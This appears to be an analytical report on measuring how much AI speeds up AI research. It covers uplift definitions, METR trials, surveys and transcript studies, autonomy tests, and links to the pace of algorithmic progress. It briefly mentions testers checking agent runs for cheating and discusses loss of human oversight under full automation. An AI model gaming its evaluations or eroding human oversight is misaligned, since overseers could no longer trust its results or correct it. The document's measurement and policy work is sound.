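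- **Value:** the week's output was worth 4.5 experiments and is now worth 9.6, so the uplift is about 2.1x.

A trigger set at 3x would be met on the new mix, but not on the old work or on value. METR (2026) drew this distinction in its research on speed and value, and showed that under certain assumptions the three always come in the same order:

speed uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ speed uplift on new tasks

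The first inequality holds because the engineer could ignore the dashboards and run twice as many experiments as before, so the new week must be worth at least twice the old one. The second holds because, without AI, the engineer could have done a quarter of the new mix in a week. If the new mix were worth more than four times the old week, a quarter of it would have been worth more than the old week, and the engineer would have chosen it instead.

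Both steps assume that people choose the most valuable work available and that doubling every task doubles the total value. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove the result under these assumptions in *Formal Uplift*, using a theorem that economists developed for measuring the cost of living. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, Toby Ord criticised the METR economists' assumptions about value, and the economists replied that their main conclusion also holds under broader assumptions.

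The assumption about choice matters a lot in practice. In the half hour it takes to make a dashboard, the engineer could have done an eighth of an experiment, so a dashboard worth a fifth of an experiment is worth making. If the dashboard is worth only a twentieth and the engineer makes it anyway because they enjoy it, the value uplift drops to about 1.9x, below the speed uplift on the old work. The speed uplift on the new mix is still 4x.

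The gap between the speed measures widens as AI speeds up some tasks more than others. METR gives the example of an engineer who divides the day between writing documents and writing code. If AI makes the coding twice as fast, the speed uplift is 1.33x on the old tasks and 1.5x on the new ones. If it makes the coding five times as fast, the figures are 1.67x and 3x, and the value uplift is about 2.2x.

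METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for low-value work that people do only because AI has made it quick. A few such tasks can dominate a measure of speed. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, imagines spending five minutes a day with ChatGPT on literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. Measured by speed, those five minutes make an 8-hour day count as 16 hours of work.

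A real case from Anthropic is harder to judge. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it, and Anthropic counts the project among those that wouldn't have happened without AI. The fixes may have been very useful, but nobody had given up four years of other work to make them, which suggests that they were worth less to the company than that other work.

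People may also think of the wrong tasks when they estimate their own uplift. Anthropic's March poll asked staff about projects they would have been working on regardless, which should exclude Cadillac tasks, and the median answer was 4x. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think of their current tasks anyway and so overestimate. In METR's own survey of 349 technical workers, the median was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question.

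A regulator who can measure only speed can still use the ordering. In the dashboard example, value uplift must lie between 2x and 4x if the engineer chooses well. A value trigger set at 1.5x has therefore been met, and one set at 5x has not, whatever a dashboard is worth. Only a trigger set between 2x and 4x requires someone to put a value on the work.

### The limit set by work that AI does not speed up

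So far the engineer's core task has been a single block of work that gets twice as fast. Most research jobs also include work that AI may not speed up at all, and Amdahl's law gives the exact speedup for the whole job.

Suppose a job takes one unit of time, a share s of it is coding, and coding becomes k times faster. The other work still takes 1 − s, and the coding now takes s/k. The new total is (1 − s) + s/k, so the whole job is faster by a factor of

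1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If half the job is coding and coding becomes ten times faster, the job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the time it used to, a speed-up of 1.8x. If coding becomes a hundred times faster, the speed-up is 1.98x. It can never exceed 2x, because the other half of the job takes as long as before. A company with jobs like this would never meet a trigger set above 2x unless AI also helped with the other half or people changed what they worked on.

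Modest help with work other than coding makes a large difference. Starting from the 1.8x case, making coding instantaneous adds only 10%, while making everything else 30% faster instead raises the total to 2.3x. A company that reports only its coding gains could therefore miss most of the later speedup.

The share s has to be measured from before people had AI. In the 1.8x case, coding takes up only 9% of the engineer's time afterwards (0.05 out of 0.55). An auditor who surveyed the staff today and put 9% into the formula would get 1.09x. The company would appear to have gained almost nothing from AI, because the 9% already reflects the faster coding.

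Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing coding and other work in the same proportions, which makes it a lower bound. Cunningham shows that if people reallocate their time sensibly, output rises by a factor between Amdahl's figure and k. Amdahl's figure applies when each part of the work is useless without the rest, and k applies when more code can fully replace everything else. If AI makes a tenth of someone's work five times faster, the gain is between 8.7% and 400%.

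### Anthropic's eightfold figure

The eightfold rise in code per engineer in Anthropic's June 2026 essay is relative to 2021–2025. If that rise meant coding was eight times as fast, and coding had been half the job, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of about 1.8x.

But the law's assumption rules out that reading. If engineers had kept code and other work in fixed proportions, and AI had not sped up the other work, they could at most have doubled both. An eightfold rise means that at least one of three things happened: engineers wrote more code for each piece of research, AI sped up the rest of their work too, or the same work now takes more lines.

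The choice of baseline also matters. Elsewhere in the same essay, Anthropic compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024 alone. Code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and rose during 2025, so including 2025 raises the baseline. The difference is small here, around 10% if output in 2025 averaged one and a half times its earlier level.

A moving baseline would matter far more. Output was already 5.8 times the old level in the first quarter of 2026, so a rule that compared each quarter with the one before would have recorded a rise of only 1.4x in the second quarter. Similarly, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared people using two AI models and found a 1.8x speed-up with the newer one. This does not show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

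### Kwa's inference from code to research

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out the labour uplift behind the eightfold figure. The argument starts with a standard economic formula, in which research output depends on the amount of code C and the amount of other work N:

output = C^s × N^(1 − s)

As before, s is the share of time spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and assumes that AI does not help with other work. If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

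This formula builds in a particular view of how well code can substitute for other work. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with a more general one, in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, can vary. When σ is 0, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and extra code is useless without more of the rest. When σ is large, they are like butter and margarine. If U is the labour uplift, k the speed-up per hour of coding, and M the rise in total code, then

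U = [s × k^(σ − 1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = k^σ / U^(σ − 1)

When σ is 0, the first equation is Amdahl's formula. The second follows from the first if people divide their time most productively. Since M is known to be 8, Kwa can choose a value of σ and solve for the rest.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
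| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The labour uplift hardly changes from row to row because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. That frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers code nearly all day, and a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough to explain the eightfold increase.

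Kwa acknowledges that this stability is a coincidence specific to an eightfold rise in code. For a fiftyfold rise, the same equations give a labour uplift of 3.7x when σ is 0.5 and 13.5x when σ is 2. A regulator therefore could not keep using a rule based on Kwa's conversion as code output grew.

The result also depends heavily on s, which Kwa holds fixed while admitting considerable uncertainty. In the simple formula, the labour uplift is exactly 2x if coding took up a third of researchers' time before AI, and 4.3x if it took up 70%. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divided their time in 2024.

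Kwa then allows for AI speeding up routine code more than code where mistakes are serious. This lowers the estimate to between 2.3x and 2.7x, and Kwa settles on a central figure of about 2.5x for coding agents alone. AI help with other work would add to this. For example, a 30% speed-up in that work would raise the simple estimate from 2.83x to 3.22x.

### Objections to the inference

All of these estimates treat a line of code from 2026 as equivalent to a line from before 2025. Kwa cites an early-2025 METR trial in which developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for the middle of that range reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to about 4.4x and the labour uplift to between 1.8x and 2.1x. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more of the rise than that, because by the end of 2025 AI was already writing most of the code and output per person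 was only 2.5 times the old level. The rise from there to 8x would need another explanation, unless researchers had stopped reading the code and let it grow longer than necessary.

Some of the new code may also be Cadillac tasks. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR build a tool to visualise a project's dependencies, and redo a project's entire statistical method for one check. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog doubted that well-run companies would accept much low-value code, since developers are responsible for what they submit. That is a fair point about quality, but a well-written dashboard can pass review and still contribute little to research.

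Nate Rush, a colleague who read a draft, thought Kwa had inferred too much from a single metric. He argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5x. Kwa's simple formula then gives a labour uplift of only 1.6x, close to Redwood Research's low-confidence guess of about 1.55x for Mythos Preview.

Readers who replied to Kwa questioned the assumption that people divide their time well. Kwa reasons that researchers wouldn't write so much code unless it was worthwhile, so code must substitute fairly well for other work. One reader pointed out that code could instead be a poor substitute, in which case researchers must be spending their time badly. Anthropic's staff may write more code than is useful because it has become enjoyable, or because managers can see it. The reader also thought that most of the new code might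 go into products such as Claude Code, which could be good business without advancing research. Kwa accepts that research would have sped up less if the gains were concentrated in non-research jobs.

The eightfold figure is therefore compatible with a labour uplift above or below 2x, so a trigger set at 2x could not rely on it. Part of the disagreement could be settled with little effort. One suggestion in the replies was to take samples of code written by people and by AI, have an AI delete every line it can without changing what the code does, and compare how much of each is left.

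## Measuring uplift, and whether autonomy is easier to measure

Researchers can measure uplift without having to interpret lines of code if the same people do some tasks with AI and others without it. METR ran a randomised trial of this kind in early 2025, but when it tried again later that year, many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Researchers have since turned to surveys, agents' transcripts and company records, which leave them to estimate or assume what the comparison would have shown. Tests of what an agent can do alone avoid much of this problem, and outsiders can run them. A replacement trigger therefore seems easier to apply than an uplift trigger, though less so as the work gets longer and messier.

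### The trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

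METR's trial defined each task before randomly deciding whether the developer could use AI, so the task was the same either way. Earlier field experiments had found that AI raised developers' output by 14% to 51%, but they counted lines of code, commits or pull requests, all of which can rise without any more work getting done.

Over 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, which is a speed uplift of about 0.84x. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics predicted a cut of 39%, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

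The result is no longer a good measure of AI's usefulness. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, and people who know a codebase that well have less to gain from help. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, found evidence for five, and warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what the developers believed and what happened is still relevant, because every later survey of uplift depends on the same kind of belief.

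The trial was also precise enough for a trigger. Its confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, or 0.98x to 0.72x the speed, which is far below a twofold speedup.

### Why the follow-up broke down

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. By then, agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become common among open-source developers. The following February, METR (2026) reported that the results had become unreliable.

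A growing share of developers would not take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI, even though they could choose the tasks and METR paid them $50 an hour. METR had cut the rate from $150, which probably added to their reluctance, but it attributes most of the reluctance to higher expectations of AI. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

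Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

A few missing tasks like that can hide most of the uplift. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a speed uplift of 1.9x. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured results will show no uplift.

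Agents also made it hard to measure how long a task took, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was busy. A developer who supervises three agents for an hour and logs the full hour for each task has recorded three hours of work. Some developers also produced better or worse code with AI than without it. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI group.

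The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These are speed uplifts of about 1.22x and 1.04x, and both intervals include zero effect. METR thinks the uplifts are probably lower bounds, since the missing people and tasks are the ones AI would have helped most.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this. The speedup was 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The analysis can cover only the tasks developers submitted, so it can't show how much AI would have helped with the rest.

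The direction of the bias is a serious problem for a government with a 2x trigger. The most favourable end of the returning developers' interval is only 1.6x, which in an unbiased trial would be good evidence that the trigger had not been met. It isn't good evidence here because the tasks that could have pushed the figure above 2x may never have entered the trial.

The bias is less certain for value uplift than for speed. The developer with the 20-hour task might never have done it without AI, in which case the 1.9x overstates how much more valuable the work became. METR places the tasks in its trials between the ones people would choose without AI and the ones they choose with it.

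METR has considered several changes to its study design, most of which have drawbacks. Giving every developer the same task would prevent them from withholding inconvenient tasks, but they would no longer be doing their own work. Randomly assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would make the choice of tasks matter less, but it would also make recruiting harder and the estimate noisier. Shorter experiments with higher pay might keep more developers in the study. In November, METR piloted a comparison of two AI models on a set task, so that nobody had to work without AI.

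An AI company could order some of its staff to work without AI for a month, but the greater the uplift, the more output it would lose. At laboratory B, where 500 engineers each produce ten times what they would without AI, a no-AI group of 50 would lose 90% of its output, or 9% of the whole laboratory's. A company competing to release the next model is unlikely to accept that loss voluntarily, so a regulator who wants a real control group would probably have to require one.

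### Asking people

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median response was 3x on the single question about speed and ranged from 1.4x to 2x on the three questions about value. For value, METR asked how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of the respondent working without AI the team would need as a replacement, and what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI.

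Two of the value questions should have given nearly the same answer, because someone who would have needed two months to match one month's work would have produced half the value in one month. The answers still differed noticeably. If a trigger were set at a value uplift of 1.5x, a company could stay below it by choosing the question that gives lower answers, even if everyone answered honestly.

The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may well have had stronger views on AI than those who didn't. The response rate was much higher among METR's own staff and contacts, and the staff reported the lowest value uplift of any group. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and corrected for overconfidence, but they may have overcorrected, or their work may differ from other people's.

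Some of the highest answers look wrong. Seven respondents gave a figure of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

The 2025 trial gives a rough idea of how large the error might be. Developers in the trial believed they were working at 1.25x when they were at 0.84x, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's value medians by 1.5 brings them down to between 0.9x and 1.3x. That correction comes from 16 people using a tool many of them hadn't tried before, and there is no good reason to expect the same error in 2026. But a correction of that size would determine whether most plausible triggers had been met, and nobody has measured the current error.

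Changes in reported uplift over time may be more trustworthy than its level. Asked one question about value, the median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3x in March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x a year later. If people always overstate uplift by the same factor, the rise of about 50% in the first year is correct even though both levels are wrong. METR would like to repeat the survey with the same people, which would replace the recalled figure with one they gave at the time.

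METR also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who are closer to decisions about what AI is worth to the company. METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and framing of Anthropic's staff survey. It also suggests attaching real consequences to survey answers. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but METR treats this as weak evidence because the offer was hypothetical and the employer gets most of the benefit. A future survey could actually take away some respondents' access for a month.

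### Estimating from transcripts

Coding agents keep a transcript of every session, so a company already has a record of what its engineers asked for and what they got. A researcher at METR used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR technical staff in January 2026 to estimate how much time AI had saved them.

GPT-5 read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. Its instructions were to leave out failed work, abandoned work and time spent setting up the agent. To measure the time spent with AI, the researcher counted the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, however many agents were running, which avoids the double counting that was a problem in the second trial.

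Dividing one time by the other gave time savings of about 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person. METR treats each figure as a soft upper bound on that person's uplift. The transcripts cover only the work people chose to give to Claude Code, and leave out meetings and other work where AI may save no time. They also include Cadillac tasks, which people wouldn't have done without AI. In a sample of eight pieces of work by one staff member, these tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time the work would have taken by hand.

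GPT-5's estimates also tended to be high. When METR compared them with 34 human estimates, GPT-5's were typically within a factor of two or three, more often above than below. Several staff also estimated their own savings for a few days, and all their estimates were lower than the figure from the transcripts. People in the 2025 trial had overestimated their savings, which suggests that the transcript figures, which are higher still, are also overestimates.

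The upper bound is soft because it could be too low for someone who gets even more help with work outside Claude Code. But if it holds, it can show that a trigger has *not* been met. A person with a bound of 1.5x is almost certainly below a 2x trigger, while someone with a bound of 13x could be above or below it. The second trial could show that a trigger has been met. If its lower bound had been 2.5x, a 2x trigger would have been met despite the bias. A regulator could combine the two kinds of study, but they would show whether the trigger had been met only if the threshold fell outside the range between the two bounds.

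In the transcripts, the person with the largest savings averaged at least 2.3 main agents at a time, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR thinks its trial design may understate the uplift of people who run multiple agents at once. But some of what the additional agents do may not be worth much.

### Comparing companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares companies that adopted AI tools at different times, instead of using a control group or relying on guesses. Its data, from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams, cover about 300 million work events at 718 companies from 2021 to March 2026. If early and late adopters would have followed the same trend without the tools, the difference that opens up between them after adoption is the effect of the tools.

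In one study, companies added 30% more lines of code after adopting agents. The number of tasks and projects they finished rose by a small amount that could have been chance, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Reviewing the new code took longer, and more of it needed revision. The study counts a company as an adopter even if many of its engineers rarely use the tools, so its figures provide little evidence about heavy users.

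This method would be hard to apply to the companies that a trigger is meant for. The leading AI companies all use agents heavily, so there is no similar company without agents to compare them with. An outsider could track the same records at one AI company over time, but would then have to separate the effect of agents from the effects of new staff, more chips and everything else that changed.

### What an autonomy test takes

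For its time-horizon test, METR gets access to a model, tries different agent software on a small practice set, then runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Nobody at the company has to change how they work. In practice the process takes at least one to two weeks. The thousand or so runs should take about a day, but equipment fails, tasks need repairs, and several people check suspicious runs for cheating.

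Uplift studies take longer than autonomy tests and use more of people's time. The 2025 trial collected data from February to June and took about 490 hours of developers' work, worth some $74,000 at METR's rate of $150 an hour. The survey cost roughly $49,000 in payments to respondents, although a company surveying its own staff could avoid most of that. Building the tasks for autonomy tests is also expensive, but testers can reuse them on the next model.

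That makes autonomy tests easier to repeat. METR's two trials differed in the developers, the projects, the pay and what people expected of AI, so nobody can attribute all of the difference between their results to better models.

Autonomy tests have an even greater advantage in access. Anyone can test a released model, and a company can let outsiders test an unreleased one without showing them how its staff use it. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks, with ten business days of access through Anthropic's API. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining acceleration at Anthropic, using internal data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic still redacted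 most of the evidence the team had found most informative.

Time horizons, like uplift studies, need a no-AI baseline, because they depend on how long people take to do the tasks without AI. For long tasks, those times are mostly estimates. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But testers can reuse the baseline for time horizons, whereas an uplift study needs a new one each time.

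A replacement trigger needs no baseline if it is a list of tasks that an agent passes or fails, like the fifty engineering jobs in the example of an auditor's rule. But a trigger that compares the agent with people, as the superhuman coder definition does for speed, requires knowing how long the tasks take people.

### When the tasks run out

An autonomy test works only while some of its tasks are too hard for the best models. METR's January update increased its set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or more, but the larger set gave precise estimates for only about one more generation of models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the update lowered the top of the confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the top of the interval was 5.5 times the estimate. Cotra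 counted 19 software tasks in the set that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once.

By May, METR was warning on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more, because recent models failed so few of the tasks. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

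A test that has become too easy can still show whether a model has passed a low threshold. Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so it had clearly met a four-hour trigger, but it was unclear whether it had met a 24-hour one. Governments usually want a warning about something that hasn't happened yet, however, which puts the threshold in the range where the test is least reliable.

Uplift has no such ceiling. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, a conference series, Joel Becker of METR pointed out that a multiplier can keep rising from 2x to 3x or 5x after a benchmark has reached its maximum. But the experiments that measure uplift best stop working as it grows, because fewer people will agree to work without AI. METR ran into both problems within a few months, as its tasks had become too easy for the models and the developers in its experiments were becoming unwilling to work without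 them.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and most have answers that a program can check. The people it times are skilled but new to the task, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new contractor could do in two hours than to what an engineer who knows the project could do. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

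Naam compared horizons for the same models and found that, at 80% success, those on METR's scale were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These conversions are rough, but an inspector who used a benchmark horizon to estimate the length of real work an agent could handle would probably get a figure that was far too high.

Benchmarks can also underestimate agents' abilities. Cotra cites agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons had suggested. The projects were unusually well specified, which may be why the agents did better than expected.

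The uplift trials come closer to real work because the developers chose tasks from their own projects. This made a large difference in early 2025, when models scored impressively on benchmarks but slowed these developers down. Using real tasks is an advantage only if the study gets a fair sample of them, however, and the first trial limited tasks to about two hours, while the second lost many of the tasks for which AI was most useful.

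Autonomy is easier to measure than uplift when a trigger defines it as passing a published set of tasks. If the trigger concerns an engineer's whole job, an inspector can't measure autonomy just by running a released model on a set of tasks. The inspector also has to know which tasks came up at the company, how often the agent finished them and how often someone had to correct it. Getting that information requires the same kind of access to the company as measuring uplift does.

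Transcripts could supply some of this evidence for both definitions. They record how much time a person spent on a task and how often that person had to step in, and METR suggests using them to study autonomy as well as uplift. Their main bias is that people mostly give agents tasks they expect the agents to finish. A regulator could reduce this bias by requiring the company to pick some tasks at random and try an agent on each one first.

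## Which definition better tracks the pace of AI progress

Testing whether an agent can do an engineer's whole job takes about as much access to a company as measuring uplift does, so ease of measurement can't settle the choice between the two definitions. How well each one tracks the pace of AI progress is more important. Labour uplift tracks a doubling of the pace more closely, though how closely depends on a disputed question about computing power. Replacement matters more for speedups well beyond a doubling, and a test for it can give an earlier warning.

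### The case for uplift

The argument for an uplift trigger is that the danger comes from the pace of progress, which depends on effective labour and computing power, and that uplift measures effective labour.

Fast AI progress is dangerous because safety work doesn't speed up to match. Chan and colleagues point out that people already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because its results are harder to measure. In IFP's most worrying scenarios, jumps as large as the one in cybersecurity skills with Claude Mythos would happen every week or every day.

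Some of the danger would remain at an ordinary pace, however. IFP treats the loss of human oversight as a separate route to harm, and allows that full automation might only keep capabilities growing at their current rate. If agents did all the research at a laboratory and its next model still arrived on schedule, the few researchers left might no longer know the code well enough to spot a mistake. There would also be fewer of them to object if the company's leaders misused what it built. This situation would set off a replacement trigger but not one based on the pace of progress.

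The pace of AI progress depends on labour and computing power mostly by definition. Companies improve their models by training them with more computing power or by finding better methods, which takes researchers to think of ideas and chips to test them. Improvements in data fit this account less neatly. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public methods and public data from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. Some of the improvement in data came from better filtering, which is research that AI can speed up, and some came from copying more of the web, which depends much less on researchers. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, so the proportions may be different at a leading company.

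Labour uplift measures labour by definition, but the same uplift can go with very different rates of progress. The rate also depends on how many chips researchers have for experiments and how much of the progress was already coming from better methods.

### From labour to the pace of progress

Researchers often measure AI progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new model is trained with twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold.

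In the example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold a year, for combined growth of 9x. Doubling that pace means growth of 81x in a year. Faster research doesn't make chips arrive sooner, so computing power still contributes a factor of 3 and algorithms must contribute 27, which is three years of improvement at the normal rate (3 × 3 × 3). Algorithms must therefore improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

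In general, let a be the share of normal growth that comes from algorithms, measured in logarithms so that the yearly factors add up. To raise the overall pace by a factor of m, algorithms must improve faster by a factor of

g = 1 + (m − 1)/a

With a at one half and m at 2, g is 3. If algorithms supply two thirds of normal growth, g is 2.5.

Labour has to rise by more than g, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Economists often describe two inputs of this kind with a Cobb-Douglas function:

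rate of algorithmic progress = L^α × K^(1 − α)

Here L is effective labour, K is the computing power available for experiments, and α is the weight of labour. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, α is one half, and progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling progress without more chips takes 3² = 9 times the labour. If algorithms only need to improve 2.5 times as fast, it takes 2.5², or about 6 times the labour.

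Faster coding alone is unlikely to produce a ninefold labour uplift. By Amdahl's law, even instantaneous coding would make research nine times as fast only if coding had been eight ninths of the work, and Kwa put the share at about half. Kwa's more generous formula lets researchers substitute additional code for other work, but at that share code output would still have to rise 81-fold, whereas Anthropic's had risen eightfold.

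*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering by 1.6x but overall AI progress by only 1.15x to 1.2x. A trigger set at a doubling of coding speed would therefore go off long before the pace of progress doubled. That might suit a government that wants an early warning, as long as nobody treats the warning as a measure of that pace.

### How much progress comes from algorithms

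Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a study by Ho and colleagues that found a threefold improvement a year between 2012 and 2023, and itself estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold a year. The table applies the formulas above to each estimate, assuming that computing power grows threefold a year and that labour and experiment compute matter equally.

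| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Share of normal growth | Speedup in algorithms needed to double the pace | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 50% | 3x | 9x |
| 6x | 62% | 2.6x | 6.8x |
| 16x | 72% | 2.4x | 5.7x |
| 60x | 79% | 2.3x | 5.1x |
| Algorithms supply all growth | 100% | 2x | 4x |

The labour needed falls only from 9x at the lowest estimate to about 5x at the highest, so the disagreement matters less than it seems to. MIRI's figures also measure catch-up progress, which is probably easier than advancing the frontier. Catch-up progress is the drop in the cost of training a model to a level that another model has already reached.

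In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single training run.

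If algorithms supply nearly all the growth, doubling the pace takes a labour uplift of about 4x. But Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI R&D, because companies need large amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Giving experiment compute more weight raises the labour requirement again. If α is one third instead of one half, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress alone takes 2³ = 8 times the labour. Kaplan's account is good evidence that the size of a training run is a poor guide to a model's abilities, but it doesn't show that labour alone sets the pace.

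The statement about 10^26 operations also covers only "most" models. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could therefore have used more.

Some methods help little in a small training run and a lot in a large one, so part of what companies record as better algorithms may be the effect of larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its 2026 model with three times the computing power of its 2025 model, and calculates that matching it with the 2025 algorithms would have taken about 3.3 times as much computing power as the new model used. At the 2025 scale, the new algorithms are only 2.5 times as efficient as the old ones, so the rest of the gain depended on the larger run. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure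 their algorithms often enough to keep this error small, but wants them to publish the data.

### Why uplift has to keep rising

In November 2026, METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working for that to be true. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its investigation and saw only the public version of the results.

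Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens the range to 2 to 3 times because of doubts about how large the acceleration was and how much of it came from AI. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, squaring the wider range gives a labour uplift of roughly 4x to 9x.

That is enough to double the pace but not to keep it doubled. Researchers find the easy improvements first, and at a faster pace they run out of them sooner. Before AI contributed much, companies hired people and bought chips quickly enough to make up for the growing difficulty. Hiring hasn't sped up to match the new pace, so AI has to supply the additional labour, and the uplift has to keep increasing.

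The software loop equation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives a rough estimate of how much larger the uplift must be. In it, r is the benefit of more labour relative to the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If algorithms improve by a factor of 27 a year instead of 3, an additional factor of 9, the uplift has to grow by 9^(1/r) a year to sustain that pace. With r at 1.5, near the middle of the published central estimates, that is about 4.3x a year. A laboratory that doubled its pace with an uplift of 9x would need about 19x after six months and 39x after a year. If its uplift stayed at 9x, its pace would fall back towards normal.

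Cotra allows much less for several months of faster progress and estimates a current labour uplift of about 10x, but stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12x from the company's internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. Self-reports are weak evidence, but the error in METR's 2025 trial was a factor of about 1.5, and an error that large would still leave an uplift of 8x, within Cotra's starting range. A larger worry is that the staff may have been describing their speed on tasks they wouldn't do without AI.

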